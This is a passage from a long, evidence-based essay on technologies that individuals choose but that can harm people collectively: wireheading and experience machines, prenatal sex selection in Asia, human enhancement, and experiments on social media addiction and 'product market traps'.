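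The real figure could be much lower or higher, because these were unpublished results from people answering online about a device that doesn't exist. Weijers had also asked them to ignore how others would be affected. He found that people who had recently felt depressed were more willing to accept, but warned that he had tested many traits and hadn't yet corrected for the number of tests. If that result holds up, the first customers would be people with the least to lose, and their choice would be weak evidence of what suits everyone else.

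Newer work hasn't settled the matter. Kelly Inglis (2021) described a machine that gives everyone pure pleasure with no simulated world, and only 5.3 per cent of respondents thought this would be a good future. In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still thinks biases explain much of the resistance, and points to people who find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

### Bliss that still responds to the world

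In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), the British philosopher David Pearce proposed abolishing suffering without putting people in tanks. Genetic engineering and better drugs would raise everyone's usual level of happiness while leaving the ups and downs in place. Suppose a woman's mood now varies between −10 and +10, and technology shifts the range to between +70 and +100. When she smells smoke, her mood drops from 95 to 72 and she leaves the building, although she never feels bad. On this view, a signal depends on the difference between two states, so both can be pleasant, but a rat that gets the same current whatever happens around it no longer has that difference to guide it.

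Such a woman would still have real friends and do real things, so most of Nozick's objections don't apply to her. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found that people distinguish the two cases. Of their respondents, 29 per cent would enter an experience machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant feelings without replacing the world around them, and 89 per cent would take one that improved their abilities.

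It is less certain that a mild dip would work as well as misery. In 2019 doctors described a Scottish woman with a rare mutation who had hardly ever felt pain or anxiety. She was cheerful and had led a full life, but she sometimes didn't notice she was burning herself until she smelled burning. Her case gives some support to both Pearce's supporters and his critics, since she was happy but kept getting hurt.

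Letting people set their own range is also a problem, because someone who can raise the bottom from 70 to 90 might keep going until no range is left. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) suggests that a safe system would need a peak, beyond which feeling even better would make a person uneasy and inclined to turn it down. In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez-Emilsson instead proposed that people move among several kinds of good experience, so that none held them forever and they could still look after themselves. Both designs depend on users leaving the restraint in place.

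Other transhumanists have focused on whether anyone may stop people from changing themselves. In the 1990s, Max More introduced the term "morphological freedom" for the ability to alter one's own body as one likes. Anders Sandberg argued in 2001 that this should be a right, because people who own their bodies and may pursue happiness must be free to change their bodies. He meant a right against interference, so nobody would have to pay for another person's implants. It would also protect people who refuse to be modified, which mattered to him because governments in the twentieth century had sterilised people by force.

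The right Sandberg defends would protect a contented wirehead from the police, but it wouldn't make wireheading good for him or oblige anyone to sell him the electrode. Mill worried more about the sellers of alcohol than about the drinkers, and the next argument is also about the person who makes the offer.

### Powers people grow into and powers others hand them

In *Harmful Options* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an extra option can leave human beings worse off, even though a perfectly rational person could ignore it if it was worse. People take time and effort to compare options, regret the ones they gave up, and sometimes choose one they know is worse.

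He gives the example of a computer game where players can always see a corridor that leads past every enemy to the prize. Even players who never used the corridor might enjoy the game less. Commenters recognised this from real games. One played *Skyrim* on a hard setting and was tempted to lower the difficulty after every tough battle.

Some of the psychology he relied on has not held up well. He cited research in which people were less satisfied when they had more options, and an experiment in which resisting a cookie made people do worse on later tests. A 2010 review of 50 experiments found that extra options had almost no effect on average, and a 2016 joint study by 23 laboratories found little sign that self-control runs down with use. The case in which someone takes the worse option is better supported, since present bias can produce it.

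Yudkowsky developed that case in *Devil's Offers* (2008), using an example from John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*. In the novel, benevolent machines will supply any pleasure or alteration to the brain, and the law forbids anyone to prevent peaceful self-harm. A person can destroy his own judgement in one rash moment, and nobody may then cure him against his will. Yudkowsky objected to a world where people must be strong every day of their lives.

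His solution was to distinguish powers that people acquire by their own efforts from powers that others give them. Under this rule, a woman who studied neuroscience for years until she could rewire her own pleasure centres would be free to do it, but nobody should give her the finished kit. The more dangerous the act, he thought, the more of the work people should have to do themselves. He placed powers sold in a market somewhere between the two kinds.

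The economist Robin Hanson replied that the ability to recreate a power is a poor sign that someone will use it well. Data on anaesthetists support his point. They know more about opioids than almost anyone, but in the United States they have made up a larger share of doctors in treatment for addiction than of doctors overall. Easy access may explain this, but even then their knowledge didn't protect them. Another commenter thought that learning to change a brain is easier than learning to repair a change that has gone wrong.

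The distinction works better as a rule about delay than as a test of wisdom. Someone who still wants the result after ten years of studying neuroscience has probably wanted it on most days, including days when it was far off, whereas someone could buy a kit from a shop on impulse after one bad day. A long waiting period might also screen out impulsive choices, without requiring everyone to learn neurosurgery.

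Several commenters preferred commitment devices. People in Wright's novel can sign a contract that names a guardian, who may use force to keep them away from addictions. Hanson argued that one moment of good sense would then be enough to guard against every later weakness. But a signer who can cancel the contract can do so when he most needs it, and if he can't cancel it, it begins to resemble the slavery contract that Mill thought should not be enforced. Another commenter suggested copying the way Windows handles a new screen resolution, which reverts after a few seconds unless the user confirms it. For changes to the brain, the confirmation would have to come after the old settings had returned, so that the unaltered person made the decision.

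Hanson also asked who could be trusted to remove other people's choices. Yudkowsky replied that adults are very rarely justified in doing this to other adults who haven't chosen to trust them. He would let a benevolent superintelligence withhold some offers, but he distrusted governments because officials are as foolish as everyone else and have worse incentives. So for decisions people can make now, his position was close to Mill's.

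### The Great Temptation

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked why nobody has met intelligent aliens if they are common in the galaxy. In *Runaway consumerism explains the Fermi Paradox* (2006), the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that they are busy playing computer games. He argued that animals evolved to like cues that used to accompany survival and reproduction, such as sweetness or a beautiful face. Technology can supply the cues without the results, as fast food and pornography do, and this is usually easier than supplying the real thing. Miller called this the Great Temptation, and thought most intelligent species probably give in to it and die out slowly as they spend more on pleasure and less on children.

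In terms of Goodhart's law, this is a causal failure of a proxy. But the goal here is leaving descendants, which is what genes were selected for, not what most people care about. A childless couple who are happily married and enjoy video games have done badly only by that standard. Their choice harms others if so many people make it that too few are left to run the hospitals, and it harms the couple if they wanted children and never got round to having them.

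Miller gave no figures on how many children the games had prevented, and his evidence is weak. He remarked that after the invention of printing, people read more novels and had fewer children. Fertility has also fallen because of contraception, lower child mortality and women's education, and many people who play games have children.

He also raised the best objection to the extinction argument. If people differ in how well they resist temptation, and their children take after them, the resisters will have more descendants and eventually replace everyone else. He expected such people to value hard work and child-rearing and to have "a horror of virtual entertainment". He thought religious fundamentalists and opponents of consumerism were already doing this.

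An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on whether children inherit their parents' resistance. Suppose one per cent of eight billion people resist and have three children per couple, while everyone else has one. In the middle column, all the resisters' children resist too, and in the last column, half of them give in.

| Generation | Population if all their children resist | Population if half do |
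|---|---|---|
| Start | 8,000 million | 8,000 million |
| 3 | 1,260 million | 1,095 million |
| 5 | 855 million | 316 million |
| 7 | 1,429 million | 103 million |
| 10 | 4,621 million | 26 million |

With three children per couple, the resisters grow in number only if they keep more than two-thirds of their children. The Amish, who restrict their use of technology, have large families, and about 85 per cent of their children join the church. Their population has roughly doubled every 20 years. This supports Miller's reply and shows that upbringing can take the place of genes in passing on resistance. But the Amish live inside a much larger society with hospitals and markets, and nobody knows how they would fare if that society shrank.

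Even in the middle column, the population falls by almost nine-tenths over about 150 years. Selection might save the species but not many of the people alive during the decline.

### Survival without happiness

Nothing guarantees that Miller's survivors enjoy their lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered this danger in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). People spend much of their time on music, jokes, love and play. These activities may have helped their ancestors to reproduce, perhaps by showing potential mates that they were healthy and intelligent, but Bostrom saw no reason why they should always help. If beings that only worked and copied themselves could do better, they would gradually crowd out beings that also enjoyed life.

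Bostrom was thinking mainly of uploads, minds running as software. An upload could copy itself in minutes, and every copy would have exactly the same motives. It might also replace parts of its mind with more efficient modules until it was very productive but no longer conscious. Bostrom didn't claim that this would happen. He thought natural selection in ordinary human bodies was too slow to matter compared with technological change.

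Miller's aliens decline only if nearly everyone gives in, and they recover only if resistance passes down the generations. Bostrom's bad outcome could start with a few fast copiers, even if everyone else chose well. Nobody's autonomy would be violated at any point. Competition eliminates good values in Bostrom's example, whereas Hayek trusted competition between groups to eliminate bad ones over time.

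His remedy was a "singleton", a single authority, such as a democratic world government, that could coordinate the whole world and tax or restrict the copiers. It would also be the central chooser that Hayek feared, and people would have no other country to leave for, so its mistakes could be as permanent as the ones it was meant to prevent. The case for it depends on uploads being possible and on joyless ones being more efficient, and we don't know whether either is true.

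### A drug that could overwhelm a society

Turchin and Denkenberger examine the risk from wireheading most directly. They judge it "very unlikely" that reward-stimulating technology alone would cause human extinction, because it's hard to imagine everyone taking up the same activity at once. But they think the technology could contribute to a collapse through lower fertility, overdoses and self-neglect, and that a collapse from several causes might eventually lead to extinction. They give no probabilities, and their paper is a draft with one important definition left blank.

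Present methods are too awkward to spread far. Turchin and Denkenberger put the cost of implanting electrodes deep in the brain at $30,000 to $50,000, with about a 3 per cent risk of bleeding. They list what a catastrophic technology would need instead:

- People could make or use it easily, ideally from instructions alone. In 2015 researchers engineered yeast to produce an opioid, and home brewers might one day do the same.
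- It would seem harmless at first, and users would want more and more of it.
- Users would have a reason to share it.
- Its worst effects would appear only after it had become common.
- It would spread faster than laws and customs could respond.

These conditions conflict, because a device that killed people quickly would frighten others away, and one that harmed them slowly would leave time for a response. Turchin and Denkenberger also think variety offers some protection, because most people would rather have many pleasures than press one button. This is a form of the diversity argument. Variety protects people against a single device that goes wrong, but not against ten different devices that each persuade a tenth of the population not to have children.

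They expected an explosion of brain-stimulating technologies within 10 to 30 years of 2018. Natural selection works over generations, so it could not prevent a crisis that arrived that fast. Customs and laws can change sooner. Cigarettes met most of the conditions on the list: they were cheap, sociable and addictive, and the damage took decades to show. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 14 per cent in 2018, and natural selection played no part in the fall. The American population kept growing because smoking usually kills people after they have had their children. The Surgeon General estimated that smoking also caused more than 20 million early deaths in the country between 1964 and 2014.

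## The 1980s to today: prenatal sex selection and human enhancement

From the early 1980s, prenatal ultrasound let parents in China, India and South Korea learn the sex of a fetus, and many who wanted a son aborted girls. Ultrasound helped these parents have sons, but within a generation their countries had millions more young men than young women. Philosophers have since asked whether parents who could choose their children's height or intelligence would harm one another in a similar way.

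### Sons, scanners and small families

Normally, about 102 to 107 boys are born for every 100 girls, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *When Technology and Tradition Collide*. *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* (2018) reports that the figure in China rose from 106 in 1978 to 120 in 2000. The Population Reference Bureau (2013) estimated that 1.5 million girls a year were missing from the world's births. It blamed the combination of a preference for sons, an easy way to learn a fetus's sex, and a trend towards smaller families.

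A preference for sons can't skew the sex ratio by itself. Couples who keep having children until they get a boy still have as many girls as boys on average, because earlier births don't change the odds for the next one. But the preference gets harder to satisfy as families shrink. If boys and girls are equally likely, a couple with five children has a 3 per cent chance of having no son, while a couple with two has a 25 per cent chance.

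In an invented example, 400 couples each have two children and want at least one son. They leave the first birth to chance, and 200 have a girl. Of those 200 couples, 50 use scans and abortion to make sure their second child is a boy. The other 350 couples leave the second birth to chance. Although only one couple in eight selected, and only for one child, the 400 couples end up with 425 boys and 375 girls, or about 113 boys for every 100 girls.

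### The spread of ultrasound in China

China's sex ratio rose as scanners spread, but the one-child policy, introduced in 1979, could also have contributed. To isolate the effect of the scanners, Chen, Li and Meng (2010), in *Prenatal Sex Selection and Missing Girls in China*, used the fact that counties got their first machines in different years. They took the dates from the official histories of 1,572 counties, such as Tianzhen's, which records that the county hospital bought a scanner in 1989. They matched these dates to a 1992 survey covering about 500,000 births since 1975. Then they compared the change in the share of boys among births in counties that acquired a machine with the change over the same years in counties that still had none.

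Local access did not increase the share of boys among first births. It made a second child 1.3 percentage points more likely to be a boy, and a third or later child 2.4 points more likely. The increase came from families with no son yet. The table shows how much more likely these families were to have a boy than families that already had a son.

| | No machine in the county | Machine in the county |
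|---|---|---|
| Second child | 3.5 points | 8.3 points |
| Third child | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |

In the published version of the study, the three economists attributed roughly 40 to 50 per cent of the rise in China's sex ratio to local access to ultrasound. Their case for a causal effect is good, because the share of boys did not start to rise in the year before a machine arrived. But the county histories don't show how many people used the machines. Some couples probably travelled to a neighbouring county for a scan, which would make the estimate too low. Parents who hid a daughter from officials may also have hidden her from the survey.

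Scanners were not the only cause of the rise in China's sex ratio, which began in 1980, before most counties had a machine. *Land Reform and Sex Selection in China* attributes much of the early rise to the end of collective farming, after which the second child of parents with a first-born daughter was 5.5 per cent more likely to be a boy. Parents' choices were also not entirely free, since the state limited how many children they could have. Chen and colleagues found that a scanner made a second child 1.5 percentage points more likely to be a boy where officials enforced the one-child policy strictly, and had almost no effect where enforcement was weak.

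The Chinese government banned sex determination in 1989, with little success. *Empirical Essays on Development Economics in China* (Meng, 2010) explains that doctors kept doing it for relatives, friends and people who paid bribes. Local officials had targets for the number of births, so they had little reason to stop abortions.

### When the boys grew up

Parents chose sons individually, but together their choices left those sons with fewer women to marry. In *Sex Ratios and Crime* (2013), Edlund, Li and colleagues studied 30 Chinese provinces from 1988 to 2004, when the number of men per 100 women among people aged 16 to 25 rose from 102 to 106 and the crime rate rose by 82 per cent. They estimated that each 1 per cent rise in the sex ratio increased violent and property crime by 3.4 per cent. At that rate, a 4 per cent rise would have added 13.6 per cent to crime. That is close to one-sixth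 of the total increase, though they put it at up to one-seventh.

The increase in the number of men alone can't explain an effect that large. If the average man committed no more crime than before, a 1 per cent rise in the sex ratio could raise crime by at most about half a per cent. Edlund and colleagues suggest that competition for wives pushed young men into risky ways of getting money. As a check, they looked at corruption, which mostly involves older people in positions of influence, and found that the sex ratio of young adults had no significant effect on it.

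The result is fragile, however. Once Edlund and colleagues allowed for nationwide changes from year to year, provinces with more young men had no more crime than others. The effect reappeared only when they also let each province follow its own long-term trend, and it disappeared when they counted young people by where they lived instead of where they were born. Most of the men in the study were born before ultrasound scanners were common, so the study is better evidence about the effects of a shortage of women than about the effects of ultrasound.

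### Proxy, externality or injustice

For many parents, a son was partly a proxy for security in old age. A Chinese daughter usually joined her husband's family, while a son stayed and supported his parents, who seldom had a pension. This proxy worked reasonably well for a single family, unlike John and Shelley's step counts. It worked less well once many families relied on it, because a son's chances of marrying depend on how many other sons there are. Shang-Jin Wei and Xiaobo Zhang (2011) argued that parents began saving more to make their sons better matches, and that this helped raise China's savings rate.

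If parents wanted sons for security in old age, pensions should reduce sex selection. Avraham Ebenstein and Steven Leung (2010) found that the sex ratio rose more slowly in Chinese counties that offered a rural pension, though those counties may have differed in other ways.

The shortage of wives is an externality. If 118 boys grow up for every 100 girls and every woman marries a man of her own generation, 18 of the 118 men will stay single, and they are likely to be the poorest. They didn't choose the ratio and can't opt out of it. In theory the shortage corrects itself, because scarcity makes daughters more sought after. But parents who choose a son today won't see his marriage prospects for 20 years or more, and by then many other families will have made the same choice.

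Some women gained from the scarcity. Edlund and colleagues found that where men outnumbered women, husbands did more housework and wives had more say over large purchases. In *The Impact of Ultrasound Technology on the Status of Women in China*, Ebenstein, Li and Meng (2013) report that rural areas with earlier access to scanners had fewer births, more women working outside farming and lower female suicide rates. In India, Anukriti and co-authors estimated that for every five girls aborted, about one more girl survived to age five, perhaps because parents took better care of daughters they had decided to have. In China, however, Meng found that more girls died soon after birth, relative to boys, once a county had ultrasound.

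A third view is that the preference for sons is itself wrong. Suppose South Korea found a wife abroad for each of its surplus men. The men would no longer be lonely, but families would still have rejected daughters because they valued them less. This injustice existed before the scanner did. Amartya Sen wrote in 1990 that more than 100 million women were missing, mainly because families and societies had given girls less food and medical care. Chen and colleagues' table also shows a bias towards boys in counties without a scanner.

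Ultrasound made this injustice easier to carry out. The shortage of wives is an additional harm, caused by many parents succeeding in having sons at the same time. It would have happened even if every couple had wanted a son only for support in old age.

### South Korea's return to normal

South Korea's sex ratio at birth peaked at about 116 boys per 100 girls in 1990, fell to 106 by 2007 and has stayed in the normal range since. Hospitals kept their ultrasound scanners throughout, so what parents wanted or what doctors were willing to tell them must have changed.

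The government had banned doctors from revealing a fetus's sex in 1987 and increased the penalties in 1994. This may have helped, but similar bans in China and India did much less. A national pension scheme began in 1988 and reached farmers in 1995, which made sons less necessary. From 1991 daughters had an equal right to inherit. Parliament didn't vote to abolish the family register, which put a man at the head of each household, until 2005, too late to explain much.

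Woojin Chung and Monica Das Gupta (2007) put most weight on changing norms. The share of married women who said they must have a son fell from 48 per cent in 1985 to 17 per cent in 2003. They attributed nearly three-quarters of the decline after 1991 to a change of attitude across society, and the rest to the growing number of educated and urban people. Pensions and inheritance law may have helped change these norms, but the reforms overlapped too much for anyone to separate their effects with confidence.

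A weaker preference for sons may not stop the sex ratio from rising. According to the same survey answers, fewer women insisted on a son in 1990 than in 1985. The sex ratio still rose over those years because the women who did insist had a better way to select for one.

South Korea is good evidence for Mill's hope that people revise their goals through argument and example. In 2024 its Constitutional Court struck down what remained of the ban because it found that the preference for sons had faded. But this correction took almost two decades and came too late for the boys born in 1990, who turned 36 in 2026.

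China and India have moved in the same direction, though neither has reached the normal range.

| | Boys per 100 girls at an earlier high | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| China | 120 (2000) | 111 (2020 census) |
| India | 112 (2015–17) | 109 (2022–24) |
| South Korea | 116 (1990) | 105 (2023) |

The Indian figure comes from an official sample survey, which found 918 girls for every 1,000 boys, according to Hindustan Times' *Deaths in India remain above pre-Covid rate, fertility rate below replacement*. Small families explain the differences within India poorly. NDTV's *Maharashtra Sex Ratio At Birth Raises Alarm Over Urban-Rural Divide* gives almost the same ratio for Maharashtra, where women have 1.4 children on average, as for Bihar, where they have 2.9. South Korea's fertility rate was 0.8 in 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). So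 parents can have very small families without selecting sons if they don't much mind having a daughter.

India outlawed prenatal sex determination in 1994, but in some places hardly anyone enforces the law. In Hindustan Times' *Punjab’s sex ratio hits 5-year low, dropping to 921*, a former civil surgeon in Punjab says that a state legislator threatened him after he caught a clinic breaking the law, and that he was then transferred.

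### Enhancements that go out of date

Ultrasound lets parents choose a child's sex but can't give the child new abilities. Human enhancement, the use of technology to raise people's capacities above the normal range, might one day do that. A right to modify oneself wouldn't settle whether parents should be free to enhance their children.

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that steady progress in enhancement could make everyone's life worse. He compares enhancements to phones, which go out of date within a few years. People can replace an old phone, but some enhancements happen only once. Parents who select an embryo can choose only among the embryos they have and the traits that geneticists can predict at the time. Brain implants may have to go in during early childhood, while the brain can still learn to use them.

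If such enhancements improved as fast as consumer electronics, each group of children would outperform those born a few years earlier. Sparrow thinks people's peak relative to others, which now lasts 20 or 30 years, might last only two or three. In what he calls an "enhanced rat race", people would work furiously in their early twenties and then spend decades losing ground to younger people.

A simple model shows how this could happen without anyone's abilities declining. Suppose workers are aged 20 to 64, with equal numbers at each age, and each year's children have slightly better memories than those born the year before. At 20, a woman has a better memory than any older worker. By 25, with her memory unchanged, she is no longer in the top tenth, and by 43 she is in the bottom half.

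Parents may want their daughter to have a good memory for its own sake, without wishing to outdo anyone. She still has to compete with people born later, so the collective trap Sparrow describes doesn't depend on vanity or envy.

He admits that his conclusion depends on the pace of progress. If improvements took decades, people would age out of competition much as they do now. Average scores on intelligence tests rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century, and workers did not become obsolete at 25. Embryo screening hasn't yet been shown to produce faster gains. Ehud Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing the best of about ten embryos would add roughly 2.5 centimetres of height or 2.5 IQ points, compared with the average embryo. Better genetic predictions would increase these gains, but creating more embryos would help little, because in a normal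 distribution the best of 20 is only about a fifth further above average than the best of ten.

### Height and disease resistance

In *Beyond Humanity?* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan replied to the worry that enhancement is a competition some people must lose. He pointed out that many enhancements are worth more to each person when others have them too. Literacy is an old example, since reading is of little use if nobody else can write. Enhanced people might also be more productive, and some of their inventions would benefit people without enhancements.

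Tall men tend to earn more, so parents might pay for a treatment that makes their child five centimetres taller. But Nick Bostrom, who generally supports enhancement, pointed out in a 2003 article that height is largely a positional good, meaning that its value depends on being taller than other people. If every family bought the treatment, they would gain little.

Unlike height, resistance to an infectious disease benefits other people. Suppose each sick person infects three others when nobody is resistant. If half the population becomes resistant, each case leads to only 1.5 more. Once more than two-thirds are resistant, each case leads to fewer than one more, and outbreaks die out. People who didn't pay for the enhancement are then safer too. Left to themselves, parents would probably buy too much height and too little disease resistance, because they would ignore the harms and benefits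 to other people.

Intelligence and memory lie somewhere in between. A cleverer researcher may find a drug that helps everyone, but she may also take a university place from someone else. Literacy has had both effects. People who can't read benefit from medicines that literate people developed, but they can't get many jobs that once required no reading.

Sparrow accepts that shared benefits could outweigh the harm of falling behind, and thinks this must be judged case by case. But he argues that obsolescence may reduce those benefits. If each generation's implants worked only with others of the same kind, people with old implants would gain little from the new ones. More capable people might also have good reason to leave others out, just as adult bridge players don't invite a small child to be their fourth player.

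Where an enhancement would do greater harm, Sparrow thinks a majority may restrict it for everyone. He expects such rules to be workable because surgeons and doctors need licences. The history of ultrasound gives some reason to doubt this, since licensed doctors also carried out the scans in China and India, and many of them kept telling parents the sex of the fetus.

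## 2018 to 2026: social media as a field test

Social media is easier to study than sex selection or genetic enhancement, because economists can pay people to leave an app for a month and see what changes. The combined effect of parents choosing sons took 20 years to become clear, and Sparrow's enhanced children are hypothetical. Economists have found that many people use social media apps more than they plan to, as smokers with present bias do. Some people also use them mainly because others do, much as Schelling's hockey players went without helmets because others did.

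In one of the first large experiments, Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the American elections of November 2018. Compared with users who stayed, they spent more time with friends and family and more time watching television alone, knew less about the news, and felt slightly happier. After the four weeks, they used Facebook less than they had before the experiment. Perhaps they had lost the habit, or had wanted to use it less all along.

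### Payments and limits

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tried to separate these two explanations. In 2020 they recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads and asked them to install an app that recorded how long they used their phones. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, so their social media figures include some ordinary web browsing.

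Like Gruber and Köszegi, they define addiction as habit formation combined with self-control problems, which lead people to use something more than they would have chosen in advance. Habit alone can be harmless, as when someone runs every morning and is glad that it keeps getting easier.

To measure habit, Allcott and colleagues spent three weeks offering a random group $2.50 for every hour by which they reduced their use. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 per cent. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, the group still used the apps for 19 minutes a day less than people who had not been offered the payments, and in the three weeks after that, 12 minutes less, or about 8 per cent. Money can't explain the later reductions, since nobody was being paid, but they don't show a self-control problem either. Someone who was happy with their Instagram use might also take the money, and then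 find that they missed Instagram less than they expected.

Participants learned about the payments three weeks in advance. Each hour of scrolling would soon cost them $2.50, so the notice period tested Becker and Murphy's claim that addicts cut down before an expected price rise. Participants cut down by only about 12 per cent of the amount the theory predicts, and possibly not at all. Yet in surveys they correctly predicted that the payments would leave them using the apps less after they ended. They understood how the habit worked but made little or no use of that knowledge. This counts against the best-judge argument, which relies on people using what they know about themselves.

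To measure self-control, Allcott and colleagues let another random group set a daily time limit for each app. Changes to a limit took effect only the next day, and most participants could not override a limit on the spot. The limits would not help someone who always carried out her plans, and might block an app she needed in a hurry. Although nobody paid them to use the feature, 89 per cent of the group set limits, and the group's average use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over 12 weeks. In the final weeks, 78 per cent still had limits that restricted them. On average, participants would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks.

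That take-up is far higher than the 11 per cent among Filipino smokers offered a savings contract to help them quit. Being locked out of an app is a much milder penalty than losing a deposit, which may be part of the reason. The surveys also guided participants to set limits that matched the screen time they had called ideal, and Allcott and colleagues expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have achieved less.

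The 22 minutes probably understate the problem, because using the apps more on one day makes people want to use them more the next. Suppose weak self-control adds 20 minutes to someone's use each day, and each extra minute makes him want another half a minute the following day. His extra use would rise from 20 minutes to 30 on the second day and 35 on the third, and would level off at about 40 minutes a day more than he would have chosen. Allcott and colleagues fitted a more detailed model to their data and estimated that without self-control problems, people would use these apps 48 minutes less per day, a reduction of 31 per cent.

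Participants varied widely around that average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. About 42 per cent had said at the start that they didn't want to change how much they used their phones.

### Small effects on well-being

Even if a third of people's use is unwanted, reducing it improved their well-being only slightly. The payments raised an index of well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average person past about four others in a group of 100. The limits raised it by 0.04, which could be chance. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) report in *Digital addiction* that participants could concentrate better and were less distracted, but that neither treatment had a clear effect on happiness, life satisfaction, anxiety or depression. The 2018 Facebook experiment also produced a gain of 0.09,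 and a later one with Facebook and Instagram produced about 0.05. Psychological treatments such as group training typically produce gains about three times as large.

Allcott and colleagues also estimate that self-control problems cost the average user $4.62 over three weeks. At 48 minutes a day, that is about 17 hours of unwanted use, so the loss is less than 30 cents an hour. This makes sense if the extra time is mostly pleasant. A woman who meant to stop watching videos at ten but stopped at eleven may still have enjoyed most of the hour. Across 254 million American users, the loss still comes to about $20 billion a year.

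These estimates have limits, most of which Allcott and colleagues point out. The experiment took place early in the Covid-19 pandemic and before short videos took over many apps. Participants had volunteered for a study of phone use, and adjusting the estimates to match the American population made self-control problems look larger. The surveys measured the effects of at most six weeks of reduced use. The participants were adults, with an average age of 34, while most of the public argument is about children.

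These experiments also could not detect harm that depends on how many other people use social media. Each changed the behaviour of a few scattered people, whose friends mostly kept posting. If social media is bad for people partly because everyone else uses it, someone who leaves alone escapes only part of the harm and may also feel left out. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, so Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) could compare whole campuses before and after it arrived. Students' mental health worsened by roughly 0.085 standard deviations, apparently because they compared themselves unfavourably with others. That effect is also small, and Facebook was then a much simpler product.

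### What students would pay for everyone to leave

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 study in which researchers asked more than 1,000 American college students for the lowest payment they would accept to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. The researchers then drew an offer at random, a method that rewards honest answers. If a student would accept $40 but claims to need $60, she misses out on a $50 offer that she would have liked.

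The students put a price on three situations. In the first, they would leave alone while everyone else stayed. In the second, they would leave after the other participating students had also been offered money to leave. In the third, the researchers would deactivate the accounts of all participating students at their university, including their own.

| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
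|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | Want $55 | Want $47 |
| Leaving when others have had an offer too | Want $39 | Want $37 |
| Everyone taking part leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The average user wanted $55 to quit TikTok while others stayed, but would give up $24 for everyone on campus to quit. Taken at face value, these answers mean that, compared with a campus without TikTok, she is $24 worse off when she and everyone else use it and would be $79 worse off if only she quit. She therefore keeps using TikTok, even though she would prefer that nobody used it.

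Economists usually measure a product's value to people by how much they would need to be paid to give it up. By that measure, these students value TikTok highly. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that the measure fails here because it compares using the product with being left out, when it should compare using it with a world where the product doesn't exist. They use the term "product market trap" for cases where people use something they would prefer nobody had. Even a student with perfect self-control over her screen time could be in such a trap.

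Staying off the platforms did not protect non-users, who objected to them most. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of students who didn't use TikTok would pay something for the others to leave it, as would 56 per cent of those who didn't use Instagram. Including non-users raised the average amount students would pay to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram.

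To check whether the students just disliked technology companies, or disliked watching their friends stare at phones, Bursztyn and colleagues asked them the same questions about map apps, where one person's use hardly affects anyone else. Students put a large positive value on having map apps around, and only 5 per cent said they would rather live in a world without them, compared with 57 per cent for TikTok and 58 per cent for Instagram. A general dislike of technology is therefore an unlikely explanation, but students could still have a particular distaste for social media.

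### How a platform grows among people who wish it away

Bursztyn and colleagues explain how a product can attract so many people who don't want it to exist. The first users join because they like the platform. Each new user makes staying away a little worse for everybody else, until people who would never have been among the first users join to avoid missing out.

In an invented example, a college has 100 students in five groups of 20. Using a new app is worth 2 to each student in the first group and has a negative value for everyone else. A student who isn't on the app loses 1 for every ten students who are.

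| Group | Value of using the app | Value of staying off when the earlier groups have joined |
|---|---|---|
| First | +2 | 0 |
| Second | −1 | −2 |
| Third | −3 | −4 |
| Fourth | −5 | −6 |
| Fifth | −7 | −8 |

The first group joins for pleasure. The second group now loses 2 by staying off and only 1 by joining, so it joins too. That makes staying off worse for the third group, and so on. All 100 students end up using the app and 80 of them wish it didn't exist, though each made the best choice available. Even if the last four groups all left together, the second group would do better to go back, and the sequence would begin again.

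Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed people who used a platform but would have preferred it not to exist. Among them, 76 per cent of Instagram users and 40 per cent of TikTok users gave fear of missing out as their main reason for staying.

This gives companies a reason to make life worse for people who stay away. For example, TikTok hides comments from anyone without an account, and X hides full threads. A company can gain users this way without improving its product. Mill worried about sellers who profit from their customers' excesses, but these companies can also profit from the discomfort of people who haven't joined.

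### What one person can fix alone

The two experiments call for different remedies. A time limit helps a person control her own lapses and restricts nobody else. Participants who were happy with their use could ignore the feature, and 11 per cent did. A defender of individual liberty has little to object to, since each person set her own limit and could change it for the following day.

The best design for such a limit is less certain. Users will cancel a limit when they are tempted if they can do so immediately, but they may delete the app that enforces it if they can never cancel it. Allcott and colleagues gave some participants limits that they could extend after a delay of two, five or 20 minutes. If temptation fades quickly, a short wait may be enough, because users must decide to extend the limit minutes before they can enjoy the extra time. Users can still override most built-in phone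 limits immediately.

A time limit does little for a student in a product market trap. If she limits herself to 20 minutes of Instagram a day while her friends keep making plans there, she may miss those plans. She needs her friends to cut down too. Some American parents coordinate this kind of limit for smartphones through the "Wait Until 8th" pledge. Families who sign promise not to give a child a smartphone before the end of eighth grade, at about 14, but the promise takes effect only once at least ten families in the same grade have signed. More than 145,000 families have joined. Like the fishers of Alanya, they accept a limit because others do too, and parents who disagree can still buy their child a phone.

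The two problems also make each other worse. When people scroll longer than they meant to, they post and comment more, which gives their friends more to miss when they stay off. Allcott and colleagues left this interaction out of their model, but they think including it would increase the effect of self-control problems across a population. So when one person sets a time limit, friends who never set one may benefit too.

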